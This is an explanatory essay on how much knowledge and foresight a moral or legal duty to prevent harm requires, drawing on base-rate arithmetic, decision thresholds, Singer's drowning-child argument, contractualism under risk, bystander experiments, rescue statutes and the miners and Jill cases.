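# How much foresight a duty to prevent harm to others requires

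## What an agent has to know to prevent harm

A duty to prevent harm requires an agent to protect someone else from a harm that the agent did not set in motion. Philosophers have argued for such duties, courts have imposed them on therapists and police forces, and engineers have tried to build them into robots. Anyone who defines such a duty has to decide how much the agent must know before it applies.

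To prevent harm, an agent has to judge whether it is coming, when it will come, whom it threatens, and what would stop it. A mistake about any one of these can ruin the attempt. For example, a stranger looking at a phone may walk toward the kerb as a van approaches, while a second person stands close enough to shout or catch the stranger's sleeve. Most people who walk toward a kerb stop there, so the stranger may not be in danger. If harm is one second away, the helper has time only to shout or grab, but ten seconds leave time for another look. The harm may threaten the stranger or a cyclist who swerves. A shout does nothing if the stranger is wearing headphones, and a grab can pull the stranger off balance into the road.

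Engineers who work on self-driving cars have turned part of this scene into a prediction problem. *MTF-Net* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a pedestrian's position, posture and surroundings in ten or fifteen frames of video to estimate the probability that the person will start to cross within the next one to four seconds. On a standard set of dashcam recordings, it was right in 93% of cases. Of the crossings it predicted, 91% happened, and it caught 89% of all actual crossings. But someone who steps into an empty road is in no danger, so even a perfect forecast of this kind would leave out most of what a helper needs to know.

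### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

To avoid causing harm, a person only needs to know what their own actions will do. Preventing harm requires knowledge of events already under way independently of the agent, such as the speed of the van and the stranger's inattention. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, by Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys attempts to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. On Philippa Foot's account, an agent does harm by initiating a harmful sequence of events or by sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by enabling the sequence (removing a barrier to it) or by forbearing to prevent it (not taking a step that would have halted it). The helper who watches the stranger walk into the road forbears to prevent. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law covers both doing and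 allowing harm, since it forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

Foot tied the distinction between doing and allowing harm to rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and she held that it generally takes more to override a negative right. If so, a burden, or doubt about whether harm will occur, could excuse someone for failing to help when it would not excuse them for doing harm. James Rachels disputed the moral difference with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification killing and letting die each require, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can still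 be equally bad.

Jones, though, knows everything he needs to know to rescue the boy. He sees him, understands what is happening, and could lift him out. The comparison does not settle what Jones would have a duty to do if he had only heard a splash from the next room. Jonathan Bennett insisted that "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is nothing like having had no part in the matter. He is right, but what an agent could have prevented depends partly on what the agent could see.

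### Knowing, foreseeing and being able to find out

The street scene could include three more people. The first watches both the stranger and the van, and knows what is about to happen. The second is a crossing warden who is reading messages. The harm is foreseeable to the warden because a reasonable agent in that position could have predicted it, whether or not the warden did. The third is merely able to find out, because they are in an office across town and could open the feed from a traffic camera, but have no reason to. Most people would blame the warden, and few would blame the office worker.

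The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a similar problem using a case of causing harm. John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The helper's judgements about whether, when and to whom harm will come concern consequences, while judging what would stop it concerns alternatives.

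If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless the mistake was his own fault. He may have thrown away the centre's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button. Gideon Rosen describes the duty John neglected as a procedural one, a duty to inform oneself. Because of this duty, a person who could have found something out can be someone who should have known it. Michael Zimmerman argues that throwing away the booklet is itself blameworthy only if John knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. On this view, John is to blame only if his ignorance traces back to a moment when he knowingly did wrong. Zimmerman and Neil Levy think such moments are rare, and conclude that much everyday blame is mistaken. Many philosophers take this conclusion as a reason to reject the premise that blame must start from awareness.

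The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a similar division over responsibility for consequences. On a foresight view, people are responsible only for the consequences they foresaw, while on a foreseeability view they are also responsible for those they could reasonably have foreseen. Daniel Miller points out that the foreseeability view conflicts with the claim that blameless ignorance excuses, because a person can blamelessly fail to foresee something foreseeable. That person would be responsible on the foreseeability view but excused by their ignorance.

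Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Zimmerman requires the agent to foresee the particular outcome. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think foreseeing the general type of outcome is enough, and a simple case supports them. A teacher who skips her preparation and then gives a wrong answer in class did not need to foresee the question to be at fault. A helper who can tell that somebody will get hurt, but not who, is in much the same position.

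Criminal law in English-speaking countries grades fault partly by whether a person recognised the risk. If a child left unattended comes to harm, the parent is negligent if they failed to recognise a risk that a reasonable person would have recognised, and reckless if they recognised it and left the child anyway. These categories concern blame. There is a separate dispute about whether the duty itself depends on the facts (the objective view), the evidence (the prospective view) or the agent's beliefs (the subjective view).

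### Base rates and false alarms

Evidence of danger is easy to overrate when the danger is rare. Suppose that 10,000 people walk toward a kerb and 10 of them are about to step in front of a vehicle. The base rate, which is how common the harm is in the whole group, is 0.1%. Suppose also that an alarm rings for 90% of the people in danger and for 10% of the rest.

- Of the 10 people in danger, the alarm rings for 9. The tenth is a miss, a harm that nobody recognises in time.
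- Of the 9,990 people who are safe, the alarm stays silent for 8,991 and rings for 999. Acting on any of those 999 would be a false alarm, an intervention against a harm that was never going to happen.
- The alarm therefore rings 1,008 times and is right 9 times. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 9 ÷ 1,008, or about 0.9%.

A helper who heard that the alarm was "90% accurate" and inferred a 90% chance of danger would overestimate the probability about a hundredfold. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability ninefold. Accuracy alone doesn't show how useful an alarm is, since a broken alarm that never rang would be correct for about 99.9% of these people and would save none of them. If 1,000 people were in danger instead of 10, the working alarm would ring correctly 900 times and falsely 900 times, so its positive predictive value would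 be 50%.

The same thing happens with real predictions. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. They then calculated how many warnings would be correct in different populations if an algorithm flagged people who go on to the harm ten times as often as people who do not, which is slightly better than the invented alarm. In the general population, where 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, 0.1% of suicide warnings would be correct. Among people who had left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, 17% would be correct. In the same group, 16% of people harm themselves again, and 66% of warnings of repeated self-harm would be correct. In most of the pooled results, the algorithms also missed more than half of the people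 who came to harm.

The same pattern appears in pedestrian prediction. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) reports results for several systems on two versions of one dataset, the larger of which adds 2,100 pedestrians who do not cross. One system, Global PCPA, was 62% accurate overall on the smaller version and 83% on the larger, but the share of its predicted crossings that actually happened fell from 65% to 51%.

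### The break-even probability

Whether a 0.9% chance of harm is worth acting on depends on what the action costs. Let a correct intervention gain B and a needless one cost C, both compared with doing nothing, and let p be the probability of harm. On average the intervention brings a gain of pB and a loss of (1 − p)C. It does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so

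**p > C / (B + C).**

Suppose saving the stranger does 500 units of good. A needless shout does 1 unit of harm through embarrassment, so the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 501, about 0.2%. Hauling a stranger backwards by the arm does more harm, because people fall and get hurt. If a needless grab does 50 units of harm, the break-even probability is 50 ÷ 550, about 9%. With the alarm above, the helper should shout but not grab. Shouting at all 1,008 people does 4,500 units of good and 999 units of harm, while grabbing them all does the same good but 49,950 units of harm.

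The formula comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived thresholds for a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease and can order a test before deciding whether to treat. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold and treat at once if it is above a higher one. Between the two, the test is worth its risks. For the helper, watching the stranger for another second is equivalent to ordering a test.

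*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds two refinements. A treatment that prevents half as much harm is justified only if the harm is twice as likely, so the helper has to ask what would work. The required probability also doubles for a patient who minds the side effects twice as much, so two people with the same evidence can be right to choose differently.

The second refinement points to an omission in the formula, which adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. In a hospital, the same patient often stands to receive both the gain and the loss, but on the street 999 people are grabbed needlessly so that 9 can live, and none of them agreed to this. Spittal and colleagues object on the same grounds to using risk scores to allocate intensive psychiatric care, most of which would go to people who may not need it.

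Consent and rights are missing as well. The stranger may have seen the van and may not want a hand on their arm. Quinn argued that if others may injure a person whenever they would gain more than that person loses, then the person's body is not really their own and seems "to belong to the human community". Howard-Snyder objects that this does not explain why rights against interference should take precedence over other rights. Even so, it is hard to accept that a large enough B alone would determine what anyone may do to a stranger.

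The helper's own position is also left out unless someone counts it in C. Woollard argues that people need some permission to allow harm, since otherwise their bodies and belongings would always be at the service of others.

### Early warning and certainty

An agent who looks further ahead has more time to act and a wider choice of easy remedies. But there is also more time for the stranger to glance up or the van to turn off, so a forecast made from far down the pavement is less certain than one made at the kerb.

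Earthquake warnings show how severe the trade-off between certainty and time to act can get. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) starts from evidence that large and small earthquakes look alike when they begin, so a warning system has to wait to see how big the rupture grows. An ideal system would need about 4 seconds to predict light shaking 100 kilometres away. The waves that carry the shaking travel at 3.5 kilometres a second and take almost 29 seconds to arrive, which leaves roughly 25 seconds to act. For strong shaking 65 kilometres away, the system would need about 18 seconds to be confident, and the waves arrive in less than 19, which leaves almost no time to act.

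In a companion paper, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, gave their simulated system perfect knowledge of each earthquake from the first instant. Shaking still varies from place to place by about a factor of two, so errors remained. These are the results for a user who suffers damage only in very strong shaking:

| User acts when the probability of damage reaches | Alerts that are false | Damaging earthquakes missed |
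|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 98% |
| 50% | 31% | 72% |
| 10% | 70% | 27% |

An agent who waits for near certainty will prevent almost none of the harm. For a user whose damage would cost a hundred times as much as the precaution, acting once the probability reached 5% prevented 80% of the losses, although 79% of the alerts were false, while waiting for 50% prevented only 28%. Getting under a desk takes little enough effort to do early and often. But an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million by the paper's estimate, and an agent whose only remedy is that expensive may have to wait until it is too late to use it.

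But predictions over a shorter period are not always more certain. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of people discharged from a psychiatric facility harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. This lower base rate reduces the share of a fairly strong algorithm's warnings that are correct from 58% to 30%. It can be almost certain that someone will be hit on a busy road this year. That is a reason to build a crossing, but a bystander would still not know when to shout a warning, or to whom.

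The eight cases below vary in how probable the harm is, how soon it will come, whether the agent can tell whom it threatens, and whether the agent has any way to stop it. They also vary in who the agent is and how much a false alarm would burden the people it affects.

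## The drowning child and dangers that are less certain

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. The philosopher Peter Singer responded with the essay *Famine, Affluence and Morality*. He imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to pay for famine relief for the same reason.

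Singer gave two versions of his principle. In the strong version, people who can prevent something bad ought to do so unless it requires sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. Donors would therefore have to give until another pound caused them and their dependents as much suffering as it relieved in Bengal. In the moderate version, people who can prevent something very bad ought to do so unless it requires sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer believed the strong version but argued from the moderate one because he thought hardly anyone could deny it. Both versions apply even when the people in need are far away or millions of others could help instead.

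T. M. Scanlon later proposed a similar Rescue Principle, which David Miller discusses in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. It applies when people face a situation in which they can prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. It is then wrong for them not to do so.

### Taking the danger and the remedy as known

Both principles concern what a person can prevent, and neither mentions probability. The pond case doesn't require it, because the walker can see that the child is drowning and knows that an adult can stand up in the water. Singer thought famine was just as clear. "The facts about the existence of suffering are beyond dispute," he wrote, and he thought nobody disputed that rich countries could do something about it. He argued that expert observers on the spot could direct a donation to a refugee almost as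 effectively as the donor could help someone on the same block. He conceded that if people could judge their neighbours' needs better, they would have a reason to help their neighbours first, so distance could matter, but only by affecting what the helper knows and can deliver.

In a later postscript, Singer wrote that nobody has an obligation to give aid unless it is likely to work, but he did not say how likely. This condition makes duty depend on the donor's evidence, which fits awkwardly with a remark in the original essay about donors who all give at once without knowing what the others are giving. Singer held that if everyone does what they *really* ought to do, the result cannot be worse than if everyone had done less, but it can be worse if everyone does what they *reasonably believe* they ought to do. That remark makes duty depend on the actual facts, as the objective view does.

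Doubt about whether aid works has grown since then. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Theron Pummer compares saving one person from a pond at a cost of $6,000 with saving a life for every $3,000 given to a malaria charity. He concludes that someone with only $6,000 should normally give it to the charity and save two. In a review of the book, Violetta Igneski replies that Pummer must first answer sceptics such as Larry Temkin, who argues that aid agencies may do more harm than good, partly by weakening local democratic institutions. Pummer allows an exception where a donation has very little chance of saving the larger number. But on a simple count of expected lives, less extreme doubt is enough to change the answer, because the donor should save the person in the pond once each $3,000 has less than an even chance of saving someone.

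### Attempts to limit the duty

If the duty covered every serious harm that people could prevent with little sacrifice, it would take over their lives. Several philosophers have tried to limit the duty so that it still requires saving the drowning child but excludes most other cases. The limits they propose also affect how much a rescuer has to know.

Miller thinks the duty comes from a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim. When the two are close, the victim usually depends on this particular rescuer, they confront each other as people, and the victim has come within a space for which the rescuer has some responsibility. Miller adds that a rescuer has to learn of the victim's plight and then act fast enough, and both normally require being nearby. He allows for exceptions, such as the operator of the only drone in an area, who might see someone in peril through its camera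 and might then have a duty to use it to save them.

Miller imagines a passer-by who is hurrying to catch a weekly flight to Africa, where a famine relief operation will stall without him. Miller thinks he must still stop for the drowning child, even if it is absolutely certain that he would save more people by catching the plane, so the certainty of a nearby rescue is not what creates the duty. Miller also thinks people have no duty to go where they might find someone to rescue. He calls a person who deliberately avoids such places "something of a moral louse", but thinks that person wrongs nobody. His view demands much less than the duty to inform oneself that Gideon Rosen describes. Under Miller's view, the office worker who could open the traffic camera feed would have no duty to look.

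However, a rescuer can encounter someone without knowing whether they are in danger. A swimmer floating face down fifty metres from the beach may be drowning or looking at fish. A person on the beach has encountered the swimmer in both cases, and Miller's account includes no threshold for how probable drowning must be before that person has to swim out.

Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, come closer to an answer when they describe rescue as averting "threats of near-certain, serious harm". If that were a strict condition, it would excuse the person on the beach until the swimmer was almost certainly drowning. But they give this definition in their introduction without arguing for it, and their own examples include less certain harms. One concerns a woman in a malaria study in Mali whose heart defect gives her "a high risk of death" unless the researchers fly her abroad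 for surgery. Another is psychiatrists' duty to warn people threatened by a dangerous patient, though many such threats come to nothing. Rulli and Millum treat both as possible duties to rescue. It would also be odd to require near-certainty before wading into a pond, where the break-even probability is very low.

In her dissertation, *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), Igneski distinguishes rescue from aid by the kind of act that morality can demand. She argues for a perfect duty to rescue and an imperfect duty to help the needy. A perfect duty requires a particular act, such as pulling this child out of the water, and a person who does it has completely fulfilled the duty. An imperfect duty requires people to adopt an end, here helping people in need, and lets them choose how to pursue it. Igneski does not claim that either duty is stronger.

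Sticker (2019), in *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?*, asks whether Immanuel Kant's ethics can require a bystander to rescue the drowning child, since Kant treats helping others as an imperfect duty, which leaves people some freedom in how they carry it out. One of Sticker's imagined bystanders plays the child a funeral dirge because she has a duty to develop her talents and needs violin practice. Another hurries past to help a friend move a piano. Both are trying to do their duty, and the freedom Kant allows seems to permit their choices. Sticker replies that Kant bases the duty to help on the fact that people can find themselves in distress, so anyone who understands the duty will put relieving distress ahead of most other things.

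A perfect duty to check for danger could apply even when the danger is quite unlikely. Under Igneski's division, a vague danger would seem to belong with the imperfect duty, because nobody can demand a particular act until it is clear what needs doing and for whom. But a helper who hears a splash and cannot see the water still has one particular thing to do, which is to go and look. Looking takes little effort, and the helper either finds a child to rescue or learns that nobody needs help.

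### One certain death or many small risks

Checking will not always reveal a victim, because some dangers threaten a whole population and nobody can tell in advance who will suffer. A duty owed only to people the rescuer can identify would not cover these dangers. The case of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, shows the emotional force of this restriction. He died in 1987 after Oregon's public health insurance refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant, and the televised case caused an outcry that helped bring about a reform of the state's health system. Rulli and Millum still reject the restriction. A rescuer does not need to know the drowning child's name, and most people in Calcutta walk past identifiable, malnourished children every day without believing that they must help. Rulli and Millum conclude that "identifiable" in practice means that a person's need is conspicuous,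 which is a fact about the observer's psychology and no reason to favour that person.

A better argument for giving priority to identified people comes from Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Contractualism, the theory that Scanlon developed, holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Frick extends the theory to risk by measuring each person's complaint *ex ante*, before anyone knows the outcome. A 1% risk of death then gives a person a complaint one hundredth as strong as certain death would. The rival *ex post* approach is based on how badly the worst-off person will fare once the outcome is known, whoever that turns out to be.

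Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes the vaccine case that Frick uses to distinguish the approaches. A virus will kill one million children unless someone chooses a vaccine for them. For illustration, Rüger values a healthy life at 10, life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0.

| Vaccine | What happens | Deaths | Expected value for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 | 8 |
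| 2 | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | About 1,000 | 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 known children die because of their genes | 1,000 | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

In a choice between the first two vaccines, the ex post approach favours Vaccine 1. Some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is worse than a complaint about a paralysed leg. The ex ante approach favours Vaccine 2, because every parent who cared only about their own child would choose it for its higher expected value (9.99 rather than 8). On Rüger's figures, these parents would accept any risk of death below 20%, since 0.8 × 10 = 8. At a 19% risk, about 190,000 children would die.

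About as many children die with Vaccine 3 as with Vaccine 2, but Frick's approach ranks Vaccine 3 below Vaccine 1 because 1,000 particular children would face certain death. In Rüger's variation, a laboratory has tested every child and found that Vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but its computer breaks down before anyone learns which. Each child's expected value is now 9.99 again, so Frick's approach permits the vaccine. The same children will die for the same reason, and Rüger can't see why losing the test results should make the vaccine acceptable. Frick does offer some protection against deliberate ignorance. He permits such a vaccine where identifying the doomed children would cost more than anyone could reasonably spend, so an official could not avoid the problem by refusing to read an available list.

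Rüger makes the point with a case in which a villain has locked 26 people in glass boxes. One box is ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill the person inside. The others will stop a bullet, but flying fragments will leave the people inside slightly disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. Someone must choose between one shot at the weak box and 25 shots at the strong ones. If Zeta is visibly in the weak box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is 250 ÷ 26, or about 9.62, when the villain shoots the weak box, and 247.5 ÷ 26, or about 9.52, when he shoots the others. Frick's approach then implies letting the person in the weak box die to spare 25 people a minor injury, which is the sort of trade contractualists adopted their theory to avoid.

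It can also give too much weight to a person whose danger is certain. Frick discusses a miner, Jones, who will die in a collapsed shaft unless the company spends a large sum to get him out. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other workers, which would save two lives on average. Frick would save Jones, because no other worker has a claim nearly as strong as his. If there were 1,000 other workers, the money would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that at some such number the company should let Jones die. He explains this by adding a separate concern for people's overall well-being. Rüger complains that a theory can survive any counterexample if its supporters can add another principle whenever the theory gives the wrong answer.

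In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) imagines a lottery that will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. A rescuer can save either those 800 or one named Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker's risk is only one in ten thousand, so on a strict ex ante view the rescuer should save Ted. By the same reasoning, the rescuer should save Ted's left hand instead of a trillion lives, if a lottery drew the trillion from a large enough population. Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, defends the ex ante answer in cases like Ted's. According to Francis, Steuwer argues that it begs the question to describe the alternative as 800 deaths rather than as a small risk to each of eight million people. Francis replies, correctly, that both descriptions are true. This is enough to show that a rescuer who knows that 800 people will die does not have to know who they are.

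Francis goes further with a case in which nobody knows even that. The choice is between removing a one in ten thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die and saving 100 Texans from certain death. The expected numbers of lives saved are 800 and 100, and Francis would protect the New Yorkers. But 9,999 times in 10,000, the New Yorkers would have survived anyway, and the 100 Texans would have died unnecessarily. The choice also depends on an estimate that would be very hard to make. Counting only lives, protecting New York is better if the risk is above 100 in eight million, or one in 80,000. A forecaster who overestimated the danger by a factor of ten could sacrifice the Texans by mistake. The case for acting on an uncertain harm to many people is convincing when their numbers make some deaths almost inevitable, as in the vaccine trial of a million children, but weaker when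 it depends entirely on one tiny probability.

### How far ahead a rescuer must look

Suppose the walker saves the child, and the child grows up to be a tyrant who murders thousands of people. If the rightness of an act depends on all its actual consequences, the walker should have let the child drown. Nobody at the pond could have known that the child would become a tyrant, and most people would not blame the walker for failing to consider the possibility.

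The chance that a rescued child will grow up to be a tyrant is too small to affect the decision to save them. Suppose, for illustration, that one child in ten million grows up to cause 100,000 deaths. Saving a randomly chosen child would then lead to 0.01 additional deaths on average, compared with one life saved now. This comparison leaves out the good that other rescued children will do.

Miller considers a rescuer with much better evidence, a passer-by who knows that the man sinking into quicksand is Pol Pot, who led the Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia. Miller would let Pol Pot sink if he posed an immediate threat to the people around him, because that would resemble killing in defence of others. If the harm lay further in the future, Miller thinks the passer-by should pull him out, though he admits that not everyone agrees. Someone who judges acts by their consequences could still point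 out that a rescued dictator might change, or that the passer-by could pull him out and call the police. But if the passer-by knew that neither would happen, it is difficult to see why a delay of a year should cancel the claims of Pol Pot's future victims.

James Lenman raises a more general difficulty in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany, Richard, who spares a pregnant woman, Angie, whose descendants many generations later include Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that ordinary acts, especially those that affect who lives and has children, keep changing who exists for as long as there are people. The visible results are a tiny fraction of the total, so consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, have almost no idea whether saving the child in the pond is right. Lenman does not think they can solve this by assuming that the unknown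 good and bad effects cancel out, because ignorance about two possibilities is not evidence that they are equally likely.

Hilary Greaves answered part of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). For an ordinary act of help, she argued, any story in which helping leads to a distant catastrophe has an equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping leads to it. A rescue might delay a driver and so change whom he marries, but walking past might do the same. The rescuer has no more reason to expect one than the other, so these possibilities should not affect what she expects to achieve, and the decision should depend on the child's life. Greaves defends this as a judgement based on the evidence at the time, even though the act may still turn out to have terrible consequences.

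She accepted that the reply does not cover what she called complex cluelessness. This arises when there are specific reasons to expect large long-term effects, both good and bad, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a programme that saves many children's lives will affect the size of the future population, which may help or harm people who live later.

Singer faced an objection of this kind from critics who said famine relief would only postpone starvation, because the refugees' children would go hungry too. He accepted that there was good evidence for this prediction, and answered that donors who believed it should pay for population control instead. In his postscript he went further, saying there was a serious case for refusing aid to countries that took no steps to slow population growth. That is a drastic conclusion to draw from a forecast about the next generation, when the people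 who would go without food were already hungry. A relief agency planning for decades does need such forecasts, but the walker at the pond has no comparable evidence about the child's future and no time to collect any.

### Recognising an emergency

Philosophers usually stipulate that the child is drowning. A real bystander has to work it out, often from the behaviour of other people.

Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). While male students sat in a waiting room filling in a questionnaire, the experimenters fed smoke through a wall vent and watched for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would leave to report it.

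- Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke, or 75%.
- Of 10 students who waited with two actors who ignored the smoke, 1 reported it.
- Of 8 groups of three real participants, 3 groups contained someone who reported it, or 38%.

If the students in the groups had reacted as independently as those who sat alone, at least one person would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). Students who stayed in their seats had seen the smoke but concluded that there was no fire. They later told the experimenters that they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and a couple had decided it was a "truth gas". Each took the others' calm faces as evidence of safety, though the others were calm partly because they were doing the same.

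Singer considered a bystander at the pond who sees other people doing nothing. He thought that this might make the bystander feel less guilty but could not reduce the obligation. The experiment suggests that inactive bystanders can also change what a person believes is happening. This complicates Miller's account, in which the duty falls first on the whole group when several rescuers are present and the group must then divide the work fairly, because people who each privately doubt that there is an emergency will not begin to divide the work. The experiment is limited, however, because it used smoke that threatened the students themselves. It therefore measured how they recognised danger, not how willing they were to help a stranger.

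In *Why Don't Bystanders Help? Because of Ambiguity?* (1972), Russell Clark and Larry Word had participants overhear a maintenance worker fall in the next room. When he also cried out in pain, someone helped every time, whether participants were alone or in groups. When he didn't cry out, far fewer people went to help, though they could have found out what had happened by opening a door.

### What rescue statutes require a bystander to know

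Most of the English-speaking world has no general legal duty to rescue a stranger. However, according to the reference article *duty to rescue*, ten American states had laws in 2009 that required people, under certain conditions, at least to notify the police or seek help for a stranger in danger. Many European countries go further and require people to help.

Section 323c of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence not to help in an accident or a situation of common danger or need, if help is necessary and the bystander can reasonably be expected to give it. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. Sticker cites this section as one that would oblige a bystander to save the child in the pond. The offence requires intent, so prosecutors must show that the bystander at least recognised a possible emergency and accepted the chance that someone needed help. The crossing warden who was reading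 messages would be to blame for missing the van, but carelessness is not enough for guilt under this section.

Belgium dealt with knowledge more explicitly in article 422bis, which it added to its 1867 Penal Code in 1961. The article covered people who failed to help someone in grave danger, whether they had seen the situation themselves or heard about it from a person asking for help. Those who had only heard about it had a defence if the circumstances could have made them think the appeal was not serious. A telephone call could therefore create a duty without the kind of physical encounter Miller has in mind.

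Vermont's law, which dates from the 1960s, applies to a person who "knows that another is exposed to grave physical harm". That person must give reasonable assistance if it is safe to do so, unless someone else is already helping. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $100.

All three laws concern a danger that already exists, so they don't require anyone to predict that a person who is safe now will be in danger next week. They also don't require certainty that harm will follow, since a person can be exposed to grave harm without suffering it.

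In October 2016, an elderly man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, Germany. Security cameras recorded several customers stepping over or around him to use the cash machines before another customer called for help. He died about a week later. Three of the customers said they had thought he was a homeless man sleeping, so a court had to decide what they had recognised. In 2017 it rejected their explanation and fined them between €2,400 and €3,600. Medical evidence indicated that earlier help would not have saved him, but this did not excuse the customers, who could not have known it when they walked past.

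## Trapped miners, three drugs and duties under ignorance

The court in Essen judged the bank's customers by what they had recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether moral duties also depend on what people can know. Much of the debate concerns two invented cases in which someone knows what the danger is and whom it threatens, but not which remedy will work.

In the first case, ten miners are stuck underground, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is on its way. The rescuers do not know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners live. If they block the wrong one, all the water pours into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take the case from Derek Parfit, who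 credited it to Donald Regan. In a version by Shaffer, the two shafts are equally likely given what the rescuer knows. The expected number of deaths is then:

- Block shaft A: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Block shaft B: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Block neither: 1

The rescuers should block neither shaft, even though they can be certain that blocking one of them would save everyone. If p is the probability that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A leads to 10(1 − p) deaths on average, which is less than the one death from blocking neither only when p is above 90%. Rescuers who are 85% sure the miners are in A should still leave both shafts open, because blocking A would lead to 1.5 deaths on average.

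Frank Jackson published a medical case with the same structure in 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has one drug that will partly cure him. Of two others, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. Michael Zimmerman added numbers to the case, and Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) reproduces his version, in which drug A is the complete cure and drug C is the poison.

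| Option | Possible results | Value | Probability | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure or death | 50 or −100 | 0.5 each | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure | 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure or death | 50 or −100 | 0.5 each | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, Jill would have to be more than 93% sure that drug A was the cure before giving it. Most people would put death much further below a cured rash than Zimmerman does. If death counted as −10,000, she would have to be 99.9% sure.

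### Three views of what Jill ought to do

On the *objective view*, people ought to do whatever is in fact best, whether or not they can know it. On the *prospective view*, they ought to do whatever has the highest expected value given their evidence. On the *subjective view*, they ought to do whatever they believe is best. A review of Zimmerman's book *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his variant of Jill's case, in which she ought to give John a different drug on each view. One drug would in fact be best for John, Jill believes another would be, and the evidence favours a third.

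If the subjective view is only that agents ought to do what they believe is best, it gives no answer in the original cases, because Jill does not believe that any particular drug is best and the rescuers have no such belief about the shafts. A broader version bases duty on what would be best given the agent's beliefs about the situation, including the odds.

| View | Miners, if they are in shaft A | Jill |
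|---|---|---|
| Objective | Block shaft A | Give drug A |
| Prospective | Block neither | Give drug B |
| Subjective (the option believed best) | No answer | No answer |
| Subjective (best given beliefs about the odds) | Block neither | Give drug B |

Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that the subjective view lets people escape a duty too easily, by failing to believe an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence. On that view, someone on the beach who refused to believe that the floating swimmer was drowning would have no duty to swim out.

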